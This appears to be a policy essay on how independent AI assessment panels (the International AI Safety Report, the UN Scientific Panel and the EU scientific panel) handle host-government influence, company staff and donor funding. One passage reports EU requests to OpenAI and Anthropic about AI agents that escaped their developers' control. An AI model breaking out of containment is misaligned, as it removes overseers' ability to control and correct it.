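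Officials can easily get around the limit, though. An official who wants the report to play down a risk can call the evidence thin without mentioning policy, and sometimes the evidence is thin. The chair has to judge such comments on their merits, and outsiders cannot check how he does it because the procedures do not require anyone to publish the comments. The IPCC, by contrast, publishes its reviewers' comments and the authors' replies once a report is finished.

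Besides reviewing, panel members "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", according to the July 2025 list. A civil servant who will have to present the findings to a minister has a reason, when reviewing, to prefer findings the minister can accept.

### What Britain's backing makes possible

The Safety Report comes out quickly because one government pays for the staff and one chair decides on the text. The interim edition appeared about six months after the summit and the first full edition eight months after that, whereas an IPCC assessment takes five to seven years.

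The chair can also add material late, as happened with the first full edition. Writing ended on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, that were much better than those of earlier models on several hard tests. Bengio added a signed note at the front about these results and about R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The edition came out on 29 January. The note would almost certainly have missed that date if 30 governments had needed to approve it line by line.

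Supporters can also point to the institute's expertise. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in advanced models before their release, and with attracting skilled engineers to government for less than companies pay. A secretariat in the same building can consult its staff. This matters less than it might, however, because Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list no writers from the institute, though one works at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body that funds research.

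The writers' stated "full discretion" is the most important part of the case for the arrangement. The procedures and the practical circumstances both support this statement, which would be weak evidence on its own. Most of the people who wrote the 2026 edition work at universities and research groups outside the British government, and many work outside Britain. If the government ordered a finding changed, they would all have to go along with it, and someone would probably make the order public. Bengio's reputation does not depend on the post, so he could resign publicly if the government overruled him. This protection comes more from his reputation than from the procedures, so a less famous successor would have less of it.

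### What the host controls

Most of Britain's power over the Safety Report is over its staffing and schedule rather than its text. Britain can decide how many staff to provide and who they are. It can also end its support, which would remove most of the secretariat. It has some influence over timing because the secretariat is responsible for delivering each report on schedule.

So far the report's schedule has followed the calendar of international AI summits. The interim edition came out before the Seoul summit, the first full edition before the Paris summit and the second before the summit in India. This timing gives each edition an audience of ministers, and it also ties the writers' deadlines to governments' diplomatic plans.

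The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that the host, the AI Security Institute, "is not a regulator" and that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. The institute sees unreleased models only because companies let it, and so relies on what Cavanaugh and Camilleri call their "goodwill". This creates a different and perhaps more awkward interest, because a regulator can demand a model from a company that is angry about a report, whereas the institute has to ask. The institute's website also advertises a research agreement with Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose models the Safety Report covers.

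The government's interest in promoting AI has become more explicit. In July 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the prime minister decided to break up DSIT and move the institute to the Cabinet Office, which is also taking over AI strategy and efforts to get the civil service to use AI. A new taskforce will look for ways AI can help growth. Ministers already use the Safety Report to promote AI. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, Kanishka Narayan, then a minister at DSIT, wrote that the effort would "build trust, enable adoption". He signed the foreword, so readers can tell it apart from the scientists' text.

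These interests do not all favour the same findings. A government that wants people to adopt AI would prefer mild findings, and so would an institute that needs companies' goodwill. But an institute that exists to study the dangers of AI could also benefit from a report that takes them seriously. The institute also works on questions that the report assesses. It has published research on AI persuasion and on the hacking skills of models that anyone can download, and the 2026 edition has sections on influence, cyberattacks and open-weight models. Staff who organise a review of a field in which their employer competes for attention have an opportunity to favour its work, whether or not they do so.

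The IPCC has depended on governments in a similar way for decades. Each working group has a support unit, and the home government of one of the group's leaders usually pays for it. When NASA suddenly cancelled its contract for one unit, the other two working groups kept their staff because other governments paid for them. The Safety Report's support is not spread across governments in this way, so if Britain left, Mila's five people would have to do the work of 14.

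The two bodies also differ in who can check the host government. The IPCC's other member governments, nearly 200 of them, see what a support unit produces and must approve the summary, so any of them could block a summary that the host had tried to slant. This arrangement has also let governments obstruct the IPCC's work and stall its timetable. The Safety Report avoids that obstruction by leaving the check to its chair, whom the host appointed.

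The procedures and the editions' own accounts of how the scientists wrote them record no case of Britain using its position to change or delay the content. This is weak evidence, because these documents come from the people who ran the process, and an outsider would not expect to find a complaint in them. They do show some involvement by the host. The secretariat thanked the institute for "support, comments, and feedback" on the interim edition, and in 2025 it thanked Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist. The acknowledgements do not list any changes that either asked the writers to make. The first full edition missed its original date, the last quarter of 2024, by about four weeks. The wait for the Paris summit in February is a more likely reason than any disagreement over findings.

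The largest documented change in content was to the report's scope. The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI and leaves out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, which its predecessor covered. Bengio wrote that he and his colleagues had narrowed the scope after "extensive consultation", but did not say whom they consulted. As chair, he had the authority to make the change, and he gave a scientific reason for it, that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is high. Readers cannot tell from the published explanation whether the host also wanted the change.

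### The next edition

In early 2025, Britain agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they settled on a long-term international home for it. Under that agreement, Britain will run the secretariat for the next edition unless they find that home first. The secretariat's staff will presumably move to the Cabinet Office with the rest of the institute, though the July 2026 announcement does not mention them.

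The British government confirmed Bengio as chair for 2025, and he also led the February 2026 edition. The procedures do not determine who will succeed him or whether Britain would again choose the chair alone.

Bengio said the 2026 report has a narrower scope partly to complement the UN Panel, which suggests that he expects the report to continue alongside the panel rather than move into it.

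## Company researchers on AI panels, 2023 to 2026

Company employees review the Safety Report but do not write it, whereas they serve as full members of the UN Panel. A third panel, which helps the European Union enforce its 2024 AI Act, bars anyone who works for an AI company. All three have to deal with the fact that companies know things about their models that outsiders do not, but also have a lot to gain or lose from what a panel concludes.

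### Who wrote and who reviewed the Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues credit 33 writers (including the lead writers and chapter leads) and 24 senior advisers on the 2026 edition. According to their listed affiliations, none of these 57 people worked for a company that develops AI models. Most were at universities, and many of the others were at research groups such as Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

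Companies became involved later, when they reviewed the combined draft. Eighteen commented, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So did 30 civil society organisations, although one of these, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's technology industry. Reviewers could object to any sentence, but the writers decided how to respond. In the January 2025 edition, too, university and institute researchers did the writing, and companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft reviewed it.

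The 2026 list names the companies but not the employees who wrote their comments, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI's came from a safety researcher or a lobbyist. It also names about 70 "informal reviewers" without giving their employers, including James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and Allan Dafoe, who has led work on AI governance at Google DeepMind. Nothing suggests that either man asked for anything improper, but counting only the 18 companies underestimates how many company employees read the drafts.

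Listing only one affiliation per person can also hide a second. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Safety Report writer Stephen Casper and two colleagues, examined a 2024 paper that urged governments to base AI policy on evidence. It found that five of the paper's 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies that the paper did not disclose. One was a vice-president at Meta, and others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and :probabl. Gaël Varoquaux, who co-founded :probabl and co-wrote the 2024 paper, is also a senior adviser to the Safety Report, which lists him only under Inria, the French national institute for computer science. His company works mainly on open-source software for data analysis, so it has little at stake in a report on general-purpose AI, but readers could not tell from such a listing if an adviser had much more at stake.

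### Company employees on the UN Panel

Oweke's count of four members with main jobs at large American technology firms matches the United Nations' official list, *Panel Members*. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya. Joëlle Barral leads AI research at Google DeepMind, and AFP's *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* (2026) lists her as a senior director there. Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. Only Savarese's main job is in doubt, because he is also a professor at Stanford.

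Eight of the panel's 40 members hold a current company post, four of them at large American firms. Of the other four, Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops its own language models. The Russian state owns most of the bank, so he has ties to both a company and a government. Román Orús is co-founder and chief scientist of Multiverse Computing, a Spanish AI company. Tuka Alhanai is a founding partner of an AI services firm, and Awa Bousso Dramé is chief executive of a company that advises governments. Two more members, Vukosi Marivate and Piotr Sankowski, co-founded AI companies, but it is unclear from their biographies whether they still own part of them. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud and now runs a Chinese research laboratory. The biographical entries for Haitao Song and Carlos Coello Coello list no current employer.

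Some of these ties are more worrying than others. Google and Meta sell or give away the systems the panel assesses, whereas a small consultancy has little reason to care how the panel describes loss of control. Members' job titles also don't show all of their interests. No member works for OpenAI, the subject of the panel's first brief, but Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders.

Eight members cannot outvote the other 32, but they have influence and access that reviewers of the Safety Report do not. They help decide what the panel studies, hear colleagues' doubts before anyone writes them down, and know what the panel will publish before it comes out.

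Oweke recalls that governments widely agreed the panel needed protection from big technology companies. They still left company employees eligible, which suggests that they had not settled what that protection ruled out.

### The EU's ban on company employees

The EU panel's 60 experts advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act, and can formally alert it when they suspect a general-purpose model poses a serious risk across the EU. An alert can lead to an investigation or new legal duties for the model's developer, so a biased expert could do more direct damage here than on a panel that only summarises research.

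The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires members to serve in a personal capacity. Throughout their two-year term, they may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one, if this could affect their independence. They must declare any interest, including those of close relatives, that could compromise their judgement or reasonably be seen to do so. The Commission publishes the declarations and can dismiss a member who breaks the rules.

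The draft published for consultation in October 2024 required experts to have no conflict of interest at all, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). The final rule focuses on ties to AI providers, so work for a think tank or a copyright holder does not automatically count against an applicant.

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required applicants to list jobs, consulting and unpaid posts from the past five years, along with patents and any expert testimony. They also had to declare research support that they or their research institution had received from an interested organisation, including free equipment and other help in kind. Almost everyone at a large university would have to declare such support. Applicants had to declare shares only if they held more than €10,000 worth in any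 one company or if the shares carried at least 5 percent of the votes.

A declared interest did not automatically disqualify an applicant. Officials could reject the applicant, or appoint them but exclude them from certain meetings, drafting work or votes. The panel's rules were strict about employment but more lenient than EFSA's about investments. EFSA allows no shares in an affected company, while an applicant to the AI panel could hold €9,000 of shares in each of several AI companies without having to list them as investments.

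The Commission took applications from June to September 2025 and announced the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Hundreds of people applied. Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, complained that national governments, which had to approve the rules, had used that power to secure quotas. Each country in the EU or the European Free Trade Association was to have between one and three members, if qualified people applied. Nationals of these countries had to fill at least 48 of the 60 seats, and ten seats went to people from elsewhere. Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have an expert on the most advanced models, but both countries got a seat.

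Most of the members work at universities, and the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists the others as working in public bodies, independent research and civil society. Past employment at an AI company did not rule people out. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI. Marius Hobbhahn and Charlotte Stix have worked at Apollo Research, which tests new models in cooperation with their developers and would find that harder if it fell out with them. All four members' declarations are public. But as far as the public record shows, the Commission has not said how many applicants it rejected over company ties or which members it appointed with restrictions, so it is hard to know how strictly it applied the rules.

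Bengio is a member too, which puts him on all three panels.

The EU panel is much less independent of the Commission than of companies. The Commission selects the members, appoints the chair on the members' recommendation, supplies the secretariat and assigns most of the tasks. Members can start work on an alert without being asked, which is their main protection if the AI Office is reluctant to hear about a problem.

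### How company money reaches academics

A panel that excludes company employees can still include professors who have taken company money, as many have. In 2021 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the careers and funding of computer scientists at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies, and a large majority had at some point been either funded or employed by one. The measure is broad, since it treats an old student fellowship much like a current grant. The Abdallas compared the companies' support for research with the tobacco industry's, but they did not show that funded professors reached different conclusions than unfunded ones.

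In 2023, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson described in *Science* how far AI research had moved into companies. About 70 percent of new AI PhDs in North America took industry jobs in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Industry built 96 percent of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11 percent in 2010. A panel that wants people who have trained a very large model therefore has few candidates outside companies, and many of them are former company employees.

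Later work has looked at the funding of individual papers instead of researchers' careers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) found that the share of AI papers with industry funding rose from under 2 percent in 2015 to over 11 percent in 2020. This is far below the Abdallas' figures because a professor who has once taken company money also writes many papers without it. The funded papers drew more citations, and leading conferences favoured them over other research. They also tended to cite recent work and other industry-funded papers. A panel that relies on the most cited papers will therefore over-represent industry-funded research.

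Some academics hold company jobs while they teach. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of research on language technology, defines this as a conflict of interest, whether or not the person acts on it. It cites an earlier finding that, in any discipline, at most 4.6 percent of authors with several affiliations combined a university with a company. This is only partly reassuring, because the affiliations listed on a paper don't show whether an author owns shares or receives consulting fees.

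None of these studies tested whether company money is associated with different findings. Medical studies have tested this, but AI research has no equivalent, partly because the test is harder to do. Researchers can score a drug trial's outcome as good or bad for the sponsor, but a paper on a new training method usually has no such outcome. Evaluations of specific models would be easier to score, and researchers could compare developers' reported results with those outsiders get from the same model.

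A plausible worry is that industry influences which questions researchers ask. Oweke argues that industry funding tilts AI research toward commercial applications and away from AI's effects on society. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) adds that technology companies control the data scientists need, as well as much of the money. For example, someone who studies how millions of people use a chatbot usually has to ask the company that runs it for data.

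### What company staff know and can say

The best argument for full membership is that the important evidence is inside the companies. Brundage, Dreksler and many co-authors, including Bengio, point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that much of the information that matters for safety is confidential, often legitimately, and takes an expert to interpret. An outsider reading a company's published safety report may not know which tests it left out, but a researcher from that company, or even from a competitor, might notice quickly. Company researchers also see problems before they reach the literature, which helps a panel whose subject changes every few months.

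A company researcher on a panel may not be allowed to share the most useful things she knows. For example, she can say that the panel's estimate looks wrong, but not that an unreleased model disproves it. The other members must then accept or dismiss her objection without seeing the evidence for it.

Leaving the company does not always remove these limits. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between promising never to criticise it and risking the loss of shares they had already earned. Hilton said he had signed such an agreement to keep his shares. OpenAI then said it would not enforce the agreements.

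A senior researcher at an AI company may also have most of her savings in its stock, so a finding that leads to stricter regulation could cost her more than any consulting fee would pay. Recusal works badly here because an assessment of general-purpose AI concerns the researcher's employer's products throughout, whereas a toxicologist can leave the room while a panel discusses one pesticide. An employee also has a tie to only one company, and ties of that kind were associated with favourable votes in Genevieve Pham-Kanter's study of American drug advisers.

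On a panel with members from Microsoft, Google and Meta, rivals may check one another's influence when a finding concerns one company. But all three companies might prefer a panel that plays down the case for regulation.

### Membership, review, hearings or exclusion

Those who want company staff kept off panels altogether argue that managing conflicts of interest does not work. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) wrote to the Commission in September 2024, before it had chosen anyone for the EU panel. The ICCL's letter, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), quoted David Michaels, a former head of the American workplace safety agency: "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." The letter also warned that companies could challenge the Commission's decisions in court if the panel was not impartial, as had just happened to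 the European Medicines Agency. If too few experts were free of conflicts, the ICCL suggested, those with conflicts could join the AI Act's advisory forum, a separate body where companies and campaigners give their views openly.

Zenner took the opposite view. He wrote that the best people often have some tie to industry, such as a research grant or a contract to test a model, and that this need not matter if enough members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group. His defense did not extend to employment. The EU's experience partly supports both sides. The Commission filled 60 seats without current employees of AI companies, so an employment ban is workable, at least for a panel that can pay its members for tasks. It did not try to find 60 experts whose universities had never taken company money, and it probably could not have found them.

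The Safety Report's solution is review, which lets companies correct errors and point to missing evidence while people with no job to protect decide on the wording. But readers do not know what the 18 companies asked for or what they got. The Safety Report could publish the comments and replies, as the IPCC does, but leave out trade secrets. Some companies would probably say less if their comments were going to be public, but the writers should be suspicious anyway of any comment that a company will not defend in public.

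Hearings put a panel's exchanges with companies on the record. Under the EU rules, the panel's chair can have the secretariat organise a hearing if at least three members ask, and the Commission must publish the participants and the outcome. The company speaks openly for itself, so nobody has to pretend that its employee is there only as an individual. The drawback is that the company decides what to disclose.

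The EU has a partial remedy for that. A member who leads a task can ask the AI Office to demand information from a company if a third of the panel supports the request, but the Office can refuse. In the autumn of 2026, the Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent cases in which AI agents had escaped the companies' control, and panel members contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked about every time a model had broken out of containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

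Neither international panel can demand anything from a company, so the argument for including company members is stronger at the UN than in Brussels. Outside evaluators could become another source of information. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their laboratories with access much like an employee's. Disputes over what the evaluators may publish have already begun. Kalkar and colleagues warn that the companies still largely decide what gets tested, who tests it and which findings are released.

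Published review comments and hearings would probably give the UN Panel most of what company employees are free to share. Full membership adds their informal judgement, which is valuable, but it also raises doubts about every finding that suits their employers. Brundage and colleagues propose a waiting period for people who move between a company and an audit job, in either direction, and a panel could adopt a similar rule. After a year away from the company, an expert's recent experience of training a large model would still be useful, and she would no longer have a manager there, though she might still own shares in the company.

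### The UN's other AI body

In July 2026 the UN and its telecommunications agency, the ITU, brought company executives and government officials together in the AI for Good Global Commission, according to a Common Dreams article relaying a report by Axios. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, and Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, co-chair it. The first members included the chief executives of Amazon and Nvidia, Microsoft's president, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and officials from several governments. Benioff said the commission would work on AI infrastructure, the use of AI in health and education, and trust and safety.

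The commission advises and promotes rather than assessing evidence, and nobody has claimed that it is independent of industry. There is nothing wrong with having such a body, and it is close to what the ICCL had in mind for experts with conflicts. But people could easily mistake it for the UN Panel. News of the commission came out the day the panel published its *Preliminary Report*. The commission's first meeting was to take place a week later in Geneva, alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit and just after governments were due to discuss the panel's findings there. Members of the two bodies also share employers. Savarese sits on the panel in a personal capacity, while the head of his company co-chairs the commission.

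## The charge that panels favour catastrophic risk, 2023 to 2026

Critics of the AI panels say that donors have already influenced assessments without employing any of the authors or seeing a draft. A few very rich people who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or loss of human control, have paid for many of the research groups that study this danger. Specialists in it therefore have more jobs, more time to publish and more recognition among organisers than specialists in discrimination or surveillance. The critics argue that a chair who picks well-known experts in good faith will then pick too many who work on catastrophe, and they will write about what they know. A conflict-of-interest form would not reveal the problem, because nobody gave an instruction or changed a sentence.

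Critics most often name two donors. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, donates largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

### How the complaint spread

In May 2023, more than 350 scientists and industry leaders signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Hayward, 2023, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*). The Center for AI Safety, an American research group, organised the statement. That October, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy had given the centre $5.2 million in late 2022.

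Most of the Politico article was about Washington, where Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It had also given $97 million to a technology think tank at Georgetown University and more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, worried that the focus on existential danger would draw lawmakers' attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University called that focus "speculative science fiction". Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that many of its grantees did not share its concern about catastrophe, and both think tanks said that donors had no influence over their findings. A few days later, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) linked most of a new crop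 of AI policy groups to effective altruism, a movement for which preventing an AI catastrophe is one of the priorities.

Politico also wrote that researchers close to effective altruism "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. That claim is relevant to the Safety Report because Britain commissioned the report the following month.

In 2025 American officials took up the complaint. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said the predictions of "doomers" had been wrong and accused the AI company Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would suit it. He and Raji both distrusted the people warning of catastrophe, but Raji wanted rules for the harm that AI was already doing, while Sacks wanted fewer rules.

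The UN Panel faced a similar charge within a week of publishing its *Preliminary Report*. Tucker and colleagues found it unclear why the panel had emphasised advanced AI and catastrophic risk and covered inequality and the harms of existing systems in much less depth. They wrote that these emphases "mirror the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members". They objected that the panel had not explained how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers could not tell whether a topic was prominent because it mattered or because of who sat on the panel. They did not doubt those members' integrity.

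In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argued that the panel's definition of AI, as systems that "perceive, learn and act", leaves out the people who build the systems. He attributed this wording partly to Bengio's concern with existential risk. But he also showed that the OECD dropped the words "human-defined" from its own definition in November 2023, more than two years before the panel first met, which suggests an older cause. He praised a passage in which the panel blamed design and deployment decisions for most harm to the information environment.

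### Who pays the Safety Report's writers

The 2026 edition of the Safety Report lists 33 writers with their affiliations but not their funding. Fourteen worked at universities, five at institutes or agencies that rely largely on public money, and 12 at think tanks and other private research groups. Two were independent.

The two donors have made publicly recorded grants to the employers of at least four of those 12 writers. Open Philanthropy has supported Epoch AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Apollo Research, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Six more writers came from small groups with related interests, such as Forethought and SaferAI. If the same donors also funded all of those groups, the total would be ten of 33 writers.

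That count could understate or overstate donors' influence. A professor's university affiliation may hide a grant from Open Philanthropy, and current affiliations don't show past jobs. Tom Davidson of Forethought, for example, used to work at Open Philanthropy. But a grant to an employer may have paid for something unrelated to the writer's work. Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI studies AI's effects on jobs, which is not the topic critics accuse donors of promoting.

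The chair's own funding matters more, because he has the final decision on the text. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI systems that are safe by design. It started with about $30 million from donors including Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute (a campaign group that Tallinn co-founded) and Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. The 2026 edition's list of contributors names LawZero alongside Bengio's university and Mila, but does not name LawZero's donors. A report that treats loss of control as a serious danger also supports the case for funding LawZero.

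Donors with other priorities also have a presence. Vidushi Marda, a senior adviser to all three editions, now works at the AI Collaborative, which is part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic group. That group has been more concerned with democracy and rights. Senior advisers review drafts, so at least one member of a donor's staff saw the text. The organisations that reviewed the 2026 draft included no foundation linked to Moskovitz or Tallinn, but they did include some of their grantees, such as RAND.

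The critics also have funders. Tucker and colleagues disclosed grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation. The site that published their work receives money from the Omidyar Network, which also supports the UN Panel.

### Donors who own part of an AI company

Both donors whom critics name have invested in Anthropic. In 2021 Tallinn led a $124 million funding round for the company, and Moskovitz and Schmidt took part. Tallinn had also invested early in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017 and received no shares.

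Open Philanthropy also had personal ties to Anthropic. When Politico published its article, Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy official, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company, and Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from his investment back into philanthropy.

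It is not obvious what these investors would want a panel to find. Raji argued that fear of catastrophe would lead to licences that only the biggest AI companies could afford, which would protect them from competitors. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden exactly those companies and spare smaller ones. Either could be right, depending on the rule. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing in 2023 because it looked to him "like picking winners". The Safety Report recommends no policies, so investors could gain from its findings only after a further political decision.

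Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026, which makes these stakes easier to value and, once any restrictions on early investors expire, easier to sell. The listing may also bring much more money into AI safety research. Under Moskovitz's pledge, a higher share price gives his philanthropy more to spend, and Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. A research group that depends on these donors would then have an indirect interest in Anthropic's success without owning any shares, even if the donors' motives were entirely charitable.

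The listing creates a more ordinary problem for panel members, because anyone with a brokerage account can now buy Anthropic shares. Before November, few members could have bought them unless they worked at the company or knew an investor. A disclosure form that a member filled in at the start of 2026 would not show shares bought at the end of the year.

### How much space each risk gets

If donors' money had biased the Safety Report, catastrophic risks should take up more of it than its mandate or the state of the science justifies. The tables of contents of its three editions allow a rough test. The figures below are page counts from the start of one section to the start of the next, and exclude chapters on capabilities and risk management.

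| Edition | Pages on specific risks | Biological and chemical misuse, and loss of control | Cyberattacks | Share without cyberattacks | Share with cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | 22 | 5 | 1 | 23% | 27% |
| January 2025 | 87 | 19 | 7 | 22% | 30% |
| February 2026 | 51 | 15 | 7 | 29% | 43% |

Most of the space in every edition went to risks other than biological and chemical misuse and loss of control. The share for these risks rose in 2026, even though they took up fewer pages, because Bengio and his colleagues cut so much else. In the January 2025 edition, bias, the environment, privacy and copyright took up a total of 29 pages. Cyberattacks are hard to classify, since most are ordinary crime and a few could be disastrous.

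In the interim edition, Bengio and the other contributors described the likelihood of large-scale job losses, AI-enabled attacks and loss of control as "debated among researchers", rather than presenting catastrophe as settled science. Computer Weekly emphasised this debate in its headline, *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*.

The best-known survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) by Katja Grace and colleagues, supports some attention to extreme risk but does not show how much is warranted. It covered 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 percent. The spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern according to 86 percent of respondents, compared with 73 percent for dangerous groups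 using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses and 71 percent for worsening inequality. These results support the 2026 edition's decision to include a section on misuse for biological attacks, but they also make it odd that the edition has no section on inequality.

The survey is imperfect evidence. Only about 15 percent of those invited took part, the answers date from 2023, and AI Impacts, which ran it, has itself received money from Open Philanthropy. The level of concern about a risk also does not determine how many pages a report should give it, because a small chance of an enormous harm may need more explanation than a common harm that everybody understands.

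The UN Panel has a broader mandate, covering the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and it addressed most of that range. Of the eight main findings in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), three concern the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries and the gap between them and everyone else. Others cover human rights, the erosion of shared facts and the conditions that make AI useful. The report discusses loss of control in a paragraph under the finding on AI agents and in shorter passages elsewhere. It lists the misuse of biology and chemistry mainly as a gap in the evidence. The much thinner treatment of inequality that Tucker and colleagues describe is hard to see in this report, although many of its passages on inequality are brief.

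Critics have a better case when they object to the prominence given to catastrophic risk. The Reuters story carried by Business Standard (2026) opened with the warning that nothing guarantees AI will not cause catastrophic harm, while Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance, Investment, Global Cooperation* (2026) opened with the unequal distribution of benefits. Both are fair accounts of the same 59-page report, but the Reuters story reached far more readers.

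### Members who cite themselves

Tucker and colleagues were right that the panel's emphases mirror its members' research, but the pattern extends well beyond catastrophic risk. The panel cited a paper co-written by one of its members, Anna Korhonen, for its claim that AI serves only a fraction of the world's 7,000 languages. It cited another member, Tuka Alhanai, on African languages. A full-page explanation of why AI writes fluent falsehoods comes from an article by a third, Bernhard Schölkopf. Experts tend to cite what they know best, and the panel seems to have let all its members do so.

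The UN Panel also drew on Bengio's work, citing the 2026 Safety Report at least seven times under two separate entries in its reference list. It took from the report the statement that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, and the "evidence dilemma", the idea that governments must act before the evidence is complete or risk acting too late. On these points the panel repeated the Safety Report's conclusions more than it checked them.

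The two bodies also share people. Besides Bengio, at least four of the UN Panel's 40 members had worked on the Safety Report. Hoda Heidari was a writer, Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers, and Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel. Mila says that several members of its community contributed to the *Preliminary Report*.

According to the UN transcript, Bengio told the General Assembly in June that the panel's members had jointly chosen the seven themes they considered most pressing for policy, and that each member had then ranked the working groups they wanted to join. Security shares one of the seven groups with the environment, while rights and democracy have a group to themselves, as do culture, personal autonomy and child safety. This procedure gave Bengio no obvious way to impose his own priorities, but it does not meet the critics' request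 because the panel has not published the reasons for its ranking.

### Whether the mandate explains the emphasis

Defenders of the Safety Report can answer that it is mostly about danger because governments chose that subject. The declaration from the Bletchley summit stressed "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI, and Bengio and colleagues cite those words to explain why the 2026 edition concentrates on such risks. They leave broader concerns, such as fairness and privacy, to other assessments, including the UN Panel's.

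The reply is sound about the writers, but it raises the same question about the governments. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that in October 2023 Britain was pressing other governments to acknowledge at the summit that AI could do catastrophic harm. If Politico was right about who was advising the British government, donors may have influenced the mandate before there were any writers. But Politico did not show that the advisers changed Sunak's mind, and he had other reasons to worry, including a public warning from hundreds of scientists and the heads of the leading companies.

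The mandate also left room to choose the report's scope. The first two editions worked from the same summit mandate and covered bias, copyright and the environment. Bengio's essay *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* presented that breadth as a strength of the interim edition. The chair therefore chose the narrower scope of the 2026 edition.

Critics of the focus on catastrophe also worked on the reports. Raji, who had attacked that focus in Politico, helped write the interim edition seven months later and the edition after it. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts many claims about AI's dangers and abilities, has been a senior adviser to all three editions, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor helped write the last two. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, has also advised on all three. These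 critics were not token names, and any of them could have resigned in public. But senior advisers do not decide what the reports cover. Raji and the section on bias are both missing from the 2026 edition, though nothing public connects the two absences.

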